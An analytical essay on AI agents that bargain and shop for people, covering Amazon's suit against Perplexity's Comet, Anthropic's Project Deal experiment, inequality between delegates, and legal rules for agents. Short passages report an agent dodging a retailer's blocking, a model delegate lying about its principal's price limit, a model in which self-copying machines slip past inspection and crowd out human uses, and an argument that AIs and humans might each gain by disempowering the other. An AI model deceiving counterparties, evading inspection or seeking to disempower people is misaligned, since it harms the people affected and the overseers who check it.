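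Retailers differ in how much they let outside agents do. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), QVC lets agents complete purchases, while the fashion company Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but does not let agents use its own checkout. When a shopper picks a Walmart product in Google's Gemini, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket. Amazon blocks outside agents while it builds its own, which leaves a serious gap for a delegate because nearly 60 percent of the latest AI-assisted purchases PYMNTS counted ended on Amazon's website.

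Amazon has also gone to court to keep agents out of its store. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic so that Amazon could identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and California anti-hacking laws, and in March 2026 it won a temporary ban.

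Amazon complained that Comet violated its terms of service, made shopping worse and put customers' privacy at risk. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* describes another complaint, about advertising. Amazon charges advertisers when their ads appear, and it argued that AI traffic forces it to filter out views that didn't come from people. Delegates therefore threaten a shop's ad revenue as well as its control over its pages. If advertisers can no longer reach people on those pages, they have a reason to pay the delegates' companies instead.

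On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban Amazon had won against Perplexity's AI shopping agent, Comet. According to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026), Comet runs on the user's own computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page. The court concluded that it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. On September 10, it rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

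The decision gives delegates only limited protection. Retail Insight Network notes that the court limited the ruling to the facts of this case, so a court might rule differently on a delegate that shops from its company's servers while its principal sleeps. Amazon can still set terms of service, and the lawsuit continues in the lower court. In November, Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026) still listed Amazon among the retailers that block agents.

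The court's reasoning also leaves open whether anyone owes the user loyalty. Treating the assistant as the user's tool helps it gain access to the shop, but a tool has no duty of loyalty. Any such duty would have to fall on Perplexity, whose servers send instructions that guide what the assistant does there.

### What a delegate owes the other side

A delegate that cared only about its principal might lie to everyone else. Under agency law, loyalty doesn't excuse this. Kolt cites a standard legal text which says that agents should be honest with outsiders as well as with their principals.

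Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that before Anthropic sends its own agents to haggle over things like second-hand bicycles, it is consulting law firms to learn how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side.

If an owner would accept $40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay $70, the owner's delegate has no duty to reveal the $40, but it shouldn't say that a cracked frame is sound. Honesty about facts protects honest sellers as well as buyers. Suppose half of all second-hand bicycles are sound and worth $100 to a buyer, while the other half have cracked frames and are worth $20. If every delegate calls its bicycle sound, a buyer has no reason to pay more than the average of $60. Owners who want at least $70 for a sound bicycle then withdraw, and only the cracked ones remain.

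False claims about a principal's limit are a harder case. A human seller may say that $60 is the lowest possible price when it isn't, and experienced buyers give such claims little weight. Delegates make these claims too, as the Claude Sonnet 5 seller did in Erdogan and colleagues' experiment. A ban on such lies would still let a delegate keep its principal's limit secret, provided it stayed silent about the limit regardless of whether it was high or low.

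Fairness can conflict with loyalty even when nobody lies. Suppose the buyer's delegate carelessly reveals that she would pay $70. The owner's delegate could ask for $69 or propose $55, which splits the gain equally. The owner might reasonably object to losing $14 because the delegate was generous to a stranger. But Kolt raises the possibility that the same company runs both delegates, in which case the buyer is also that company's customer.

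The company could make all its delegates split gains equally whenever they know both sides' limits. People who buy about as often as they sell would lose little, and fewer deals would fail than if everyone chose a tough delegate. But the company would then be deciding what is fair for all its customers, which is a form of central value specification. A more modest default would require delegates to be honest about facts, allow them to keep limits private, and let principals decide how generous to be.

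Kolt would make AI agents loyal to broader social values as well as to their users. His example is an agent that runs an online shop and buys products that do great environmental damage. His concern is justified, since the shop's owner and customers may have no reason to stop this. But someone would again have to choose the values and how much weight a delegate should give them against its principal's wishes. For harms that lawmakers can define, a law that applies to every buyer would protect outsiders without giving each delegate a second loyalty that its principal can't see.

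## Unequal wealth and unequal delegates

A loyal delegate can't offer money that its principal doesn't have, and it may face a delegate that bargains better. Rich people could still outbid poor ones if everybody had the same delegate, and people with weak delegates would still get worse prices even if incomes were equal.

### What people can pay

Suppose a poor household would pay at most $5 a day to keep diesel fumes away from a child with asthma, while a rich driver would pay $20 a day for a shortcut down their street that saves two minutes. If the driver has a right to use the street, the household can't pay him enough to stop. Although both delegates have done their jobs well, saving the driver two minutes takes priority over protecting the child's breathing.

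Willingness to pay depends on how much people want something and how much money they have. If the household has $50 a day left after rent and bills and the driver has $1,000, then $5 is a tenth of the household's spare money and $20 is a fiftieth of the driver's.

Bargaining as a group doesn't remove this problem. Krier observes that companies can put an ugly, polluting factory in a Brazilian favela more easily than in the Hamptons, even where the favela suffers more, and he expects coalitions of delegates to help. But suppose 10,000 poor residents would each accept $100 because they need the cash, while 200 rich homeowners would each want $50,000. The company could compensate the whole favela for $1 million, but the Hamptons would require $10 million. A coalition might get the poor residents several million dollars, but the factory would still be built in the favela.

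A central system can give the child's breathing the same weight whatever the parents earn. It then has to compare an asthma attack with two minutes of a driver's time, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't provide a way to make such comparisons between people. But the comparison can be rough. Even if the system starts from what each side would pay, it will favor the household as long as a dollar matters more than four times as much to the household as to the driver. People who disagree about the right weights could still agree that it does.

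Overruling a price can also hurt the people it is meant to help. If the household would rather have $15 than clean air, and the driver would pay that for the shortcut, a ban on traffic would prevent a deal that benefits both. But here the parents would take the money and the child would breathe the fumes, so the parents' willingness to sell is poor evidence that the child would be better off.

### Redistribute first, then trade

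Economists often answer that a government should correct unequal wealth directly and leave prices alone. Their argument uses the second welfare theorem, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in 1951. An outcome is efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. According to the theorem, competitive markets can reach any efficient outcome, including a very equal one, if the government first gives people the right starting wealth.

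Suppose Ana and Ben share an economy with 100 units of heating and 100 of food. Ana feels the cold and spends three quarters of her wealth on heating, while Ben spends three quarters of his on food. If Ana starts with a fifth of everything, trade leaves her with about 43 units of heating and 8 of food. If the government first raises her share to a half, she ends up with 75 of heating and 25 of food, and Ben with the reverse. Both outcomes are efficient, but the second is also equal, and the government didn't have to know who wanted more heating to bring it about. If it had instead given each of them 50 units of each good, both would have wanted to swap.

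The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- Everyone takes prices as given, so nobody is powerful enough to bargain for a better one.
- Everything that affects people has a market and a price, which rules out externalities.
- People prefer mixtures of goods to extremes, and large producers have no cost advantage over small ones.
- The government can move wealth without changing how people behave.

The street example violates the first two assumptions because one driver and one household bargain over fumes that have no market price. Krier himself cites a 1986 paper in which the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed that externalities are the norm when information is imperfect and markets are missing.

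Under the last assumption, redistribution has its own knowledge problem. A tax on earnings discourages people from earning. Taxing their ability to earn would avoid this, but the government can't observe ability, and people would have a reason to hide it. Similarly, to give more to families with asthmatic children, the government would have to find out who they were.

Changing the result on the street would also take a lot of money. Suppose the household always offers a tenth of its spare money for clean air and the driver always offers a fiftieth of his for the shortcut. The government would have to move more than $125 a day from the driver to the household before the household could outbid him. A transfer that large might be fair, but nobody would choose its size to settle the use of one street. Cash transfers are better at equalizing people's general buying power than at protecting a particular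 need.

### Project Deal

Redistribution also doesn't help people whose delegates bargain badly. Anthropic tested how much the quality of a delegate matters in Project Deal, a classified-ads market where AI agents traded real goods on behalf of real people.

In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees from its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Each employee's answers became their agent's instructions. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without being able to consult the employees they represented.

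The experimenters ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the goods. Participants didn't know which market was real, or that the models differed, until they had judged the results.

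| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | No |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | No |

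These price differences are large for a market where the median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05. The average participant in the real market made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases, so a weaker agent would have cost them about $14 on prices alone. The gap was much bigger for some items, such as a broken folding bike that Opus sold for $65 and Haiku sold to the same buyer for $38. The price estimates may be somewhat too high, because Anthropic could compare only deals that happened, and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

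Participants mostly didn't notice the gap. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), the average fairness rating was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. These averages can hide unfair deals, since a 2 and a 6 also average 4. The participants' rankings of their whole bundles are more informative. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. A split this uneven could easily arise by chance. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so some of them may have noticed a difference that the experiment was too small to detect.

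The instructions people gave their agents mattered less than which model the agent used. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less.

The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues, and one asked his agent to be nice because he didn't want to seem like a haggler. Strangers with more at stake might bargain harder, which could widen the gap. Anthropic has also replaced both models since then, so the dollar figures are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

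The extra $2.68 a seller gets comes from the buyer, so these price gains would largely cancel out if everybody upgraded from Haiku to Opus. Each person would still have a reason to pay for the upgrade, since anyone who didn't would lose money to the rest. The extra deals could be a gain overall, unless Opus agents just got to good offers before Haiku agents did.

### Later tests

Newer experiments confirm that delegates differ, but the most capable model doesn't always win. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller negotiated how much the seller would supply and what the buyer would pay, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was.

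Between models from the same company, the stronger one usually got more of the gains. Switching the stronger model from one side to the other shifted the split by about 17 percentage points. This pattern did not hold across companies. Alibaba's most capable Qwen model kept only 27 percent of the gains when it sold to other companies' models, while Google's Gemini kept 48 percent as a seller and 67 percent as a buyer. A household that chose a model by its general test scores alone might therefore get a poor negotiator.

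Capability had a clearer effect on serious mistakes. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle group and none for the most capable.

Liang and Xu also found that, of everything they varied, the agent's stated patience affected the division most. The instructions set this patience by telling the agent how much value a deal would lose with each round of delay. This result doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's finding that instructions hardly mattered, because telling an agent to bargain hard mainly changes its style, whereas in this experiment both sides knew each other's patience and could calculate what waiting was worth.

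Patience also connects bargaining skill with wealth. Any principal can tell a delegate to be patient, but a seller who needs the money for Friday's rent can't wait until Monday. Her delegate either settles early or risks her missing the rent.

In an earlier test, wealth had the opposite effect. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate over electronics, vehicles and property. Buyers' agents with large budgets gave in sooner and got smaller discounts on the same goods, even though they were told to find the lowest price. The seller's model also affected discounts more than the buyer's. Changing the seller's model changed a GPT-3.5 buyer's average discount by 14.9 percentage points, while changing the buyer's model against a GPT-3.5 seller changed it by only 2.6. This would favour companies, which usually sell to households. But those models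 are old, and in Project Deal a better model helped buyers almost as much as sellers.

People can also get unequal results from the same model. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote the instructions for agents that negotiated for them. The results varied more than when people negotiated directly, so the instructions seem to pass on differences between people and may magnify them.

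Information is another source of advantage. In some of their double auctions, Erdogan and colleagues gave exact values and costs to only one side, while everyone knew the rankings. With all four models they tested, the informed side got a larger share of the gains as a result. A retailer with years of data on its customers could have the same kind of advantage even if its delegate and the customers' delegates ran on the same model.

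In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) add that people will differ in how many agents they can run. A landlord could have a thousand agents looking for tenants while a tenant has one looking for a flat. More agents don't always help, because similar agents duplicate more of one another's work as their number grows. Small losses can also add up if delegates trade often, as Tomašev and colleagues expect them to. A delegate that loses 10 cents on each of twenty deals a day costs its principal $730 a year.

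Delegates could also reduce existing inequalities. Sharp and colleagues mention agents that fill in forms and claim benefits for people who now miss out on them. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents could greatly reduce the power of online platforms over their users. Even a weak delegate may do better than a tired parent acting alone.

### Equal budgets for delegates

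Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving delegates equal budgets of agent currency to bid for shared resources such as computing power. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwreck survivors dividing an island's resources by auction, each with the same number of clamshells to bid. The division passes what he called the envy test if nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own.

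Ana and Ben pass this test when they start with equal wealth. Ana could have bought Ben's 25 units of heating and 75 of food for the same money, but she preferred her own bundle. Equal budgets would also change the result on the street. If each had 100 points for the month, the household might bid 30 for clean air, while the driver would probably save most of his points for something more important than two minutes of his time.

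Equal budgets don't make delegates equally good at spending them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid more effectively and that people without agents would be left out. In Project Deal, Opus saved buyers about 12 percent of the mean price, so the same budget would have gone further with Opus.

Needs are unequal too. The family with the asthmatic child has to spend 30 points on air that other families can spend on holidays. Dworkin proposed compensating people for disabilities according to the insurance that an average person would have bought without knowing their own risk, which requires somebody to estimate what that insurance would cover.

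A central authority would also have to decide which resources to include, how often to issue new points, and whether people may sell them. If people can sell points, the driver will buy them from the household and regain his advantage. If the authority bans sales, it will have to detect private payments between delegates, and some poor people will be unable to sell points for cash they need more.

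### Publicly funded delegates

Krier expects delegates to become so cheap that the rich will have little advantage, much as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. In the meantime, he suggests that governments or charities provide a basic delegate, like a public defender, for people who can't afford one. People could also get vouchers for computing power, modelled on Sweden's school vouchers.

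His comparison with phones is only partly right, because a phone works just as well when somebody else has a better one, but a negotiator may not. Still, in Liang and Xu's experiment, moving from the weakest models to the middle group almost eliminated loss-making contracts. A public delegate of middling quality could protect poor people from many such contracts, even if rich people's delegates still got better prices.

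For this to work, a government has to set a minimum quality for public delegates, raise it as private delegates improve, and decide which tasks to pay for. Krier would fund healthcare choices, education and democratic decisions generously, but not disputes over parking or lawn ornaments. He recognizes that such a list brings back the central planner, so he also considers giving everybody the same computing credits to use as they like. The government would still have to set the size of the allowance and make rules to keep public delegates independent when they bargain with the government itself, for example over a disability payment.

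A good public delegate would not help the household outbid the driver, because it would still have only $5 to offer.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* reports another proposal, which is to give agents credentials so that they deal only with others of similar ability. This could work for second-hand bicycles, where there are many possible partners. But a tenant has to deal with her own landlord's delegate, even if it is much more capable than hers. An authority would also have to test agents' negotiating ability, which is difficult if a model's results depend on its opponent as much as Liang and Xu found.

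### Equal votes

Krier's equal votes on community matters would stop the driver from winning just because he is rich. But, as with the van, they would not reflect how much each person has at stake. Suppose the ten households on the street vote on whether to close it to through traffic. If nine of them hardly notice the fumes and like having taxis nearby, the family with the asthmatic child loses nine to one.

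Somebody therefore has to decide in advance which harms no majority may impose, which questions go to a vote, and who can vote. If 500 drivers who use the street can also vote, the households will lose even if every household votes the same way. Equal votes also don't guarantee equal influence over the debate. Sharp and colleagues warn that people with more resources could overwhelm public consultations with large numbers of agents.

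The authority would also have to stop delegates from trading votes for money, since they could make such trades in seconds. If the driver paid six of the ten households $2 a day each to vote to keep the street open, he would have a majority for $12, and the shortcut is worth $20 to him.

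## The rules that delegates bargain under

A ban on selling votes has to come from outside the market, because delegates that are free to trade would trade votes too. Other rules must also come from outside because, as Hadfield and Koh point out, voluntary trade depends on property, contract and agency law. Before the carrier's delegate can make the ten households an offer, somebody must have decided whether they have a right to quiet, whether people may sell that right, whether a lodger in one of the houses has a say, and what happens if the carrier sends the van and doesn't pay.

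Each of these decisions favours some people over others, so people have to settle some questions of value before their delegates can bargain.

### Who holds the right first

In a podcast interview, *Seb Krier on AGI the Coasean Singularity* (2026), Krier suggests keeping an 11 p.m. noise curfew but using it to determine who has to pay. Before 11, a person who wants quiet would have to pay a neighbour to end a party, while after 11 the neighbour would have to pay to continue it.

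Suppose an hour of the party is worth $40 to the host and an hour of quiet is worth $25 to the woman next door. The party goes on both before and after the 11 o'clock curfew. Before 11 she gets nothing, because the most she could offer wouldn't stop it. After 11 the host pays her at least $25 an hour. If he gives fifty parties a year, moving the curfew to 10 would transfer at least $1,250 a year from him to her without making the street any quieter.

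The curfew can also determine whether the party continues. If she is short of money, she may be able to offer only $25 for quiet, but she might refuse anything below $50 to give it up if she already had the right to it and didn't depend on the cash. The endowment effect widens this gap, as it did for the parents of the newborn. The host's $40 therefore exceeds her offer before 11 but falls short of her price afterward.

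Both results are efficient, meaning no further deal would benefit both neighbours. A city can't choose between the two rules by measuring what people would pay, because the answer depends on which rule it starts with.

Krier calls the choice "deeply political". He would start with the rights people already have and leave changes to democratic politics. This avoids reopening every old dispute, but it preserves any unfairness in those rights, and some conflicts have no existing rule. One of the podcast's hosts asked about a colleague who smells bad. Krier sided with the colleague, on the liberal principle that people may do what doesn't harm others. The other host objected that the smell does harm him. Their delegates couldn't resolve this, because they would need to know who has to pay whom before making an offer.

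According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), US law mostly lets the firm that holds personal data decide on new uses, while EU and Indian consent rules leave the decision to the individual. The US approach risks exploitation, and the consent rules can tire people with requests until they refuse by default. Delegates could handle those requests with little effort from the individual, which might make data use under the two approaches more similar. But the firm would still have to pay individuals for new uses of their data under the consent rules, and not under US law.

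### Who may trade, and who answers for a deal

Krier thinks some non-market norms, such as reciprocity and being a good neighbour, are worth keeping, so he doesn't want everything to be for sale. If quiet had a price, a host who used to turn the music down when asked might expect to be paid for it.

The law also determines who can make a contract. In ancient Athens, as Hadfield and Koh recount, only citizens, who had to be registered native men, could own land or enforce a contract in court. AI agents have no comparable system of identity and registration. One solution is to register every agent to a person or company that answers for everything it does. But courts rarely hold people liable for what they couldn't foresee, and people are usually bound only by deals their agent had the authority to make. If the parents tell their delegate to "get us a better deal on mornings" and it signs away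 five years of quiet, it is unclear whether they authorized that deal.

Another solution is to make the agent itself legally responsible, with assets that a court could seize. Pearson reports in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that a few US states have introduced bills to bar AI from legal personhood, while President Milei of Argentina has proposed letting AI agents own and manage corporations. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an AI agent has no money to lose and no body to imprison. Giving the agent assets would answer only part of his objection, since it would also have to care about losing them.

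Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs basic private-law rights, including the right to make contracts. They argue that under present law, humans and AIs will probably each do best by disempowering or destroying the other, and that these rights would reduce the danger. An AI with these rights could bargain for itself as well as for a household. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether the AI's own wishes should count when it bargains over the use of a street.

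### Krier's three layers

Krier describes the limits on a delegate as nested. The outermost is the law, so no delegate may help its principal commit fraud or hire a killer. Each provider sets its own terms within the law, and a user who finds them too strict can switch to a competitor. The user decides what the delegate pursues within both limits.

The legal layer specifies values centrally, but much more narrowly than a measure of aggregate welfare does. It prohibits some actions without ranking all the others.

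The providers' layer is harder to justify, because nobody elects the companies that write the terms. According to an article in Lawfare, private companies already make the rules for much of digital life, and governments use them to do what the law would otherwise prevent. For example, US law enforcement got around warrant requirements by buying people's flight data from airlines. A company that stored everything a delegate had learned about a family could sell far more information. Limits on what the state may know would therefore have to cover what providers may sell to it.

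### Risks that nobody can price

Krier concedes that bargaining can't deal with catastrophic risks such as engineered pandemics. Someone who intends to release a pathogen doesn't want a deal, and paying them to stop would give others a reason to make the same threat. Krier wants the state to prohibit actions that create such risks.

Prices also fail when nobody means any harm. Suppose a laboratory worth $50 million plans an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the expected loss is $80 billion. But the laboratory can't lose more than it owns, so having to pay for the damage would cost it only $50 on average. Requiring the laboratory to buy everyone's consent wouldn't help either, because any of the eight billion people could hold out for more.

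The state then has to decide how much risk is too much. If it bans every experiment that could conceivably go wrong, it will also stop research that prevents pandemics. It can't get the answer from bargains between delegates, so it needs expert estimates of the danger and a judgment about how much to accept. Krier thinks the technology behind delegates could at least help the state coordinate quickly in an emergency.

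### Promises from the powerful

Krier relies on the state to enforce contracts, but nobody can enforce a contract against the state. He takes this problem from Acemoglu, who called it the problem of a political Coase theorem. *The Political Coase Theorem*, which reports a laboratory experiment, defines the theorem as the claim that, without transaction costs, people should agree on efficient policies regardless of who has more bargaining power.

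Suppose a ruler makes $10 million a year from a monopoly that costs everyone else $30 million. They could offer him $20 million a year to end it, and both sides would gain. But if they pay in advance, he can keep the money and restore the monopoly. If he gives up power first, they have no reason to pay him afterward. Even delegates that negotiate for free can't make his promise or theirs binding.

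In the experiment, people reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when using them required redistributing political power. However, the experimenters could enforce the rules, so the result shows why commitment matters but not how to get a government to commit.

Krier hopes that public records of agents' deals will make it harder to take property or pay bribes unnoticed, and that automated audits will strengthen institutions. These measures would help where courts and voters can still punish the government, but they would not bind a ruler who controlled the courts and the computers that delegates run on. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but extreme outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. People would then most need binding promises but be least able to demand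 them. A central system has the same weakness, because whoever controls it can change its weights after people have come to depend on it.

### Those without a delegate

A young child can't instruct a delegate. In Krier's example of a child with asthma, the parents decide how much the child's breathing is worth, and they receive the money.

Animals have even less protection. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) explains that legal systems have conventionally denied them legal agency because they can't bear duties, deliberate or pursue a claim, though some jurisdictions grant them qualified standing. Suppose a law gave the hens on a farm a delegate and a budget. A farmer might tell the delegate to ask for better feed, a vet might tell it to ask for more space, and an animal-rights group might tell it to ask for the farm to close. *Probing More-Than-Human Representation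 in Crisis Resilience Planning* (2026), which draws on discussions with researchers about using AI to represent other species, found that once a species is given a voice or a body, how it comes across depends heavily on the designers' choices.

Future people can't instruct a delegate or pay for anything. Suppose a mine would earn $100 million today and cause $1 billion of damage in a hundred years. A delegate for the people alive then could demand a fund that will grow enough to cover the damage. If the fund earns 3 percent a year, $52 million is enough and the mine can go ahead. If it earns 1 percent, the fund must start with $370 million and the mine isn't worth opening. Somebody alive today has to choose the rate to assume, and governments have to leave the money alone for a century.

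A central system can count the interests of children, animals and future people without giving them money or representatives. But its designers still have to decide what those interests are and how much weight to give them.

### When machines make only machines

Markets can fail people even when prices balance supply and demand. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines use electricity to make goods for people and to build new machines. Each machine's software determines how many new machines it builds before it starts making goods, and the software is copied into each new machine. Firms choose how much electricity each machine gets.

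Suppose identical machines share 100 units of electricity equally. A machine that gets e units makes 4e/(1 + e) units of output and wears out after one period. People do best with 100 machines. Each then makes two units of output, one to replace itself and one for people to consume, so people get 100 units of goods. With 300 machines, each makes only the one unit needed to replace itself, and people get nothing.

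The market can protect people if buyers can read a machine's software perfectly. Machines that build too many copies then sell for nothing, so firms give them less electricity and they die out. If buyers can't read the software perfectly, the outcome with 300 machines is also an equilibrium, because firms still maximize profit and every market clears, with machines and electricity both priced at zero.

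Ely and Szentes prove that this is then the only stable outcome, however good inspection is. Suppose a copying error produces a machine that makes 1.01 copies of itself instead of one. Inspectors count its copies with an error of up to 10 percent, and large errors are rarer than small ones, so they catch it about 0.5 percent of the time. Even if its owner destroys all its copies whenever it is caught, its descendants multiply by 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, per generation, while normal machines only replace themselves. Halving the alteration would halve its advantage but cut the chance of detection by three quarters. Some alteration is therefore always small enough to spread.

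Hadfield and Koh call this a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, which says that competitive markets produce efficient outcomes. But the takeover could be very slow. In this example, the altered machines would need about 1,400 generations to grow from one in a million to one in a thousand. If inspectors' errors were at most 1 percent, the same increase could take about 140,000 generations even for the fastest-spreading alteration.

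The proof also requires the largest errors to be extremely rare. If an error of nearly 10 percent were as likely as a small one, inspectors would catch the altered machine 5 percent of the time, and destroying its copies would make its line shrink. The model also doesn't allow inspectors to compare many machines from the same line or programmers to repair the software, though both could happen in reality. It is therefore more useful as an argument for inspecting software and controlling how it copies itself than as a forecast of what markets will do.

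### Law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about what AI systems will value. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. He expects they would look for people they like, a chance to prosper, and protection from theft and violence, rather than choose a country by how its residents answered the World Values Survey. Hanson argues that if robots get what they want mainly by trading under a law that both sides accept, people shouldn't much care what the robots want.

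He expects that when robots become vastly more capable, humans will be like retirees living on their savings. Robots would respect human property because the law protecting it would also keep the peace among robots. In a later post, *Chalmers Reply #2*, he adds that breaking contracts with older generations could unravel the contract law that everyone else depends on. He thinks enforcing such contracts is far easier than proving that AI systems and all their successors will have benign values.

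Hanson is right that rules can require less agreement than goals. The carrier and the parents could accept the same quiet hours for different reasons. But his argument depends on the law staying in force, and he admits that newcomers who can vote might overturn it. A reader of the later post imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal. The AIs would subsidize oxygen for people who already needed it, but everyone born later would have to buy it. Anyone who objects to that law needs a view about what laws should protect.

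Hanson also remarks that people don't like wild animals much, because the animals don't obey the law and are hard to form productive relations with. Powerful AIs could reach a similar view of humans with little to trade.

Existing laws also express values that people dispute, and delegates have to interpret those laws. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues that following the spirit of the law "collapses back into value alignment", because the AI has to infer what the law is for. Suppose a city bans vans before six in the morning to protect people's sleep. A delegate that followed only the wording could book a loud delivery drone that wakes people up, but not a silent electric van.

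Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, want AI systems to follow the law but describe it as a "lower bound" on good behaviour. They list decisions that somebody still has to make, such as how to interpret the law, how certain compliance has to be, and which country's law applies. For example, a delegate could run on a server in Ireland, act for a buyer in Texas and affect a family in Mexico. They prefer law mainly because it ideally comes from public, accountable institutions, while companies write most of today's specifications for AI. This is a stronger argument than the claim that law is neutral.

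### What a central layer still has to know

In some designs, a central layer sets limits and delegates settle the rest. Krier wants the state to stop planning and become a "framework guarantor". Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents may need licences to work in fields such as finance, law and critical infrastructure. Tomašev and colleagues expect some agents to represent individuals or groups and others to pursue goals that society has agreed on. An agent pursuing one of these shared goals could bid for clean air on behalf of children and future residents.

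A central layer can leave many decisions to delegates. Suppose a city allows 20 vans into a district before 6 a.m. and lets carriers trade the permits. If one carrier gains $12 a day from each early van and another gains $3, the first will buy the second's permits. The city doesn't need to know either figure, but it has to know roughly how much more harm 20 vans do than 10, and whom they affect.

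Such averages change slowly, so a central authority can learn them more easily than details like when a particular baby starts sleeping through the night. Limits based on averages can therefore stay in place for years. Krier wants noise caps to adjust as bids come in, but he accepts that constantly renegotiating property rights would destroy the incentive to invest.

The central layer may also have to regulate how delegates negotiate. In an example from *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, a creator's agent offers a discount only after three refusals, while a user's agent walks away after two. They never reach a deal, even if both would gain from one. A rule requiring a final offer before either side leaves could prevent this. Whoever wrote the rule would need to know how agents negotiate, but not what any song or photograph is worth.

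A government would need to know much more to address other harms, such as the harm that one firm's automation does to other firms in *The AI Layoff Trap*. It could charge firms for automating, but it would have to estimate the harm across the economy without any bargains to reveal it.

Delegates could supply some of the missing information. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests that they join public consultations for people who can't attend, which would give lawmakers more information than occasional elections do. But households would still have a reason to exaggerate. The city could compare their reports with the prices people accept in real trades, though those prices depend partly on the rights the city has already assigned.
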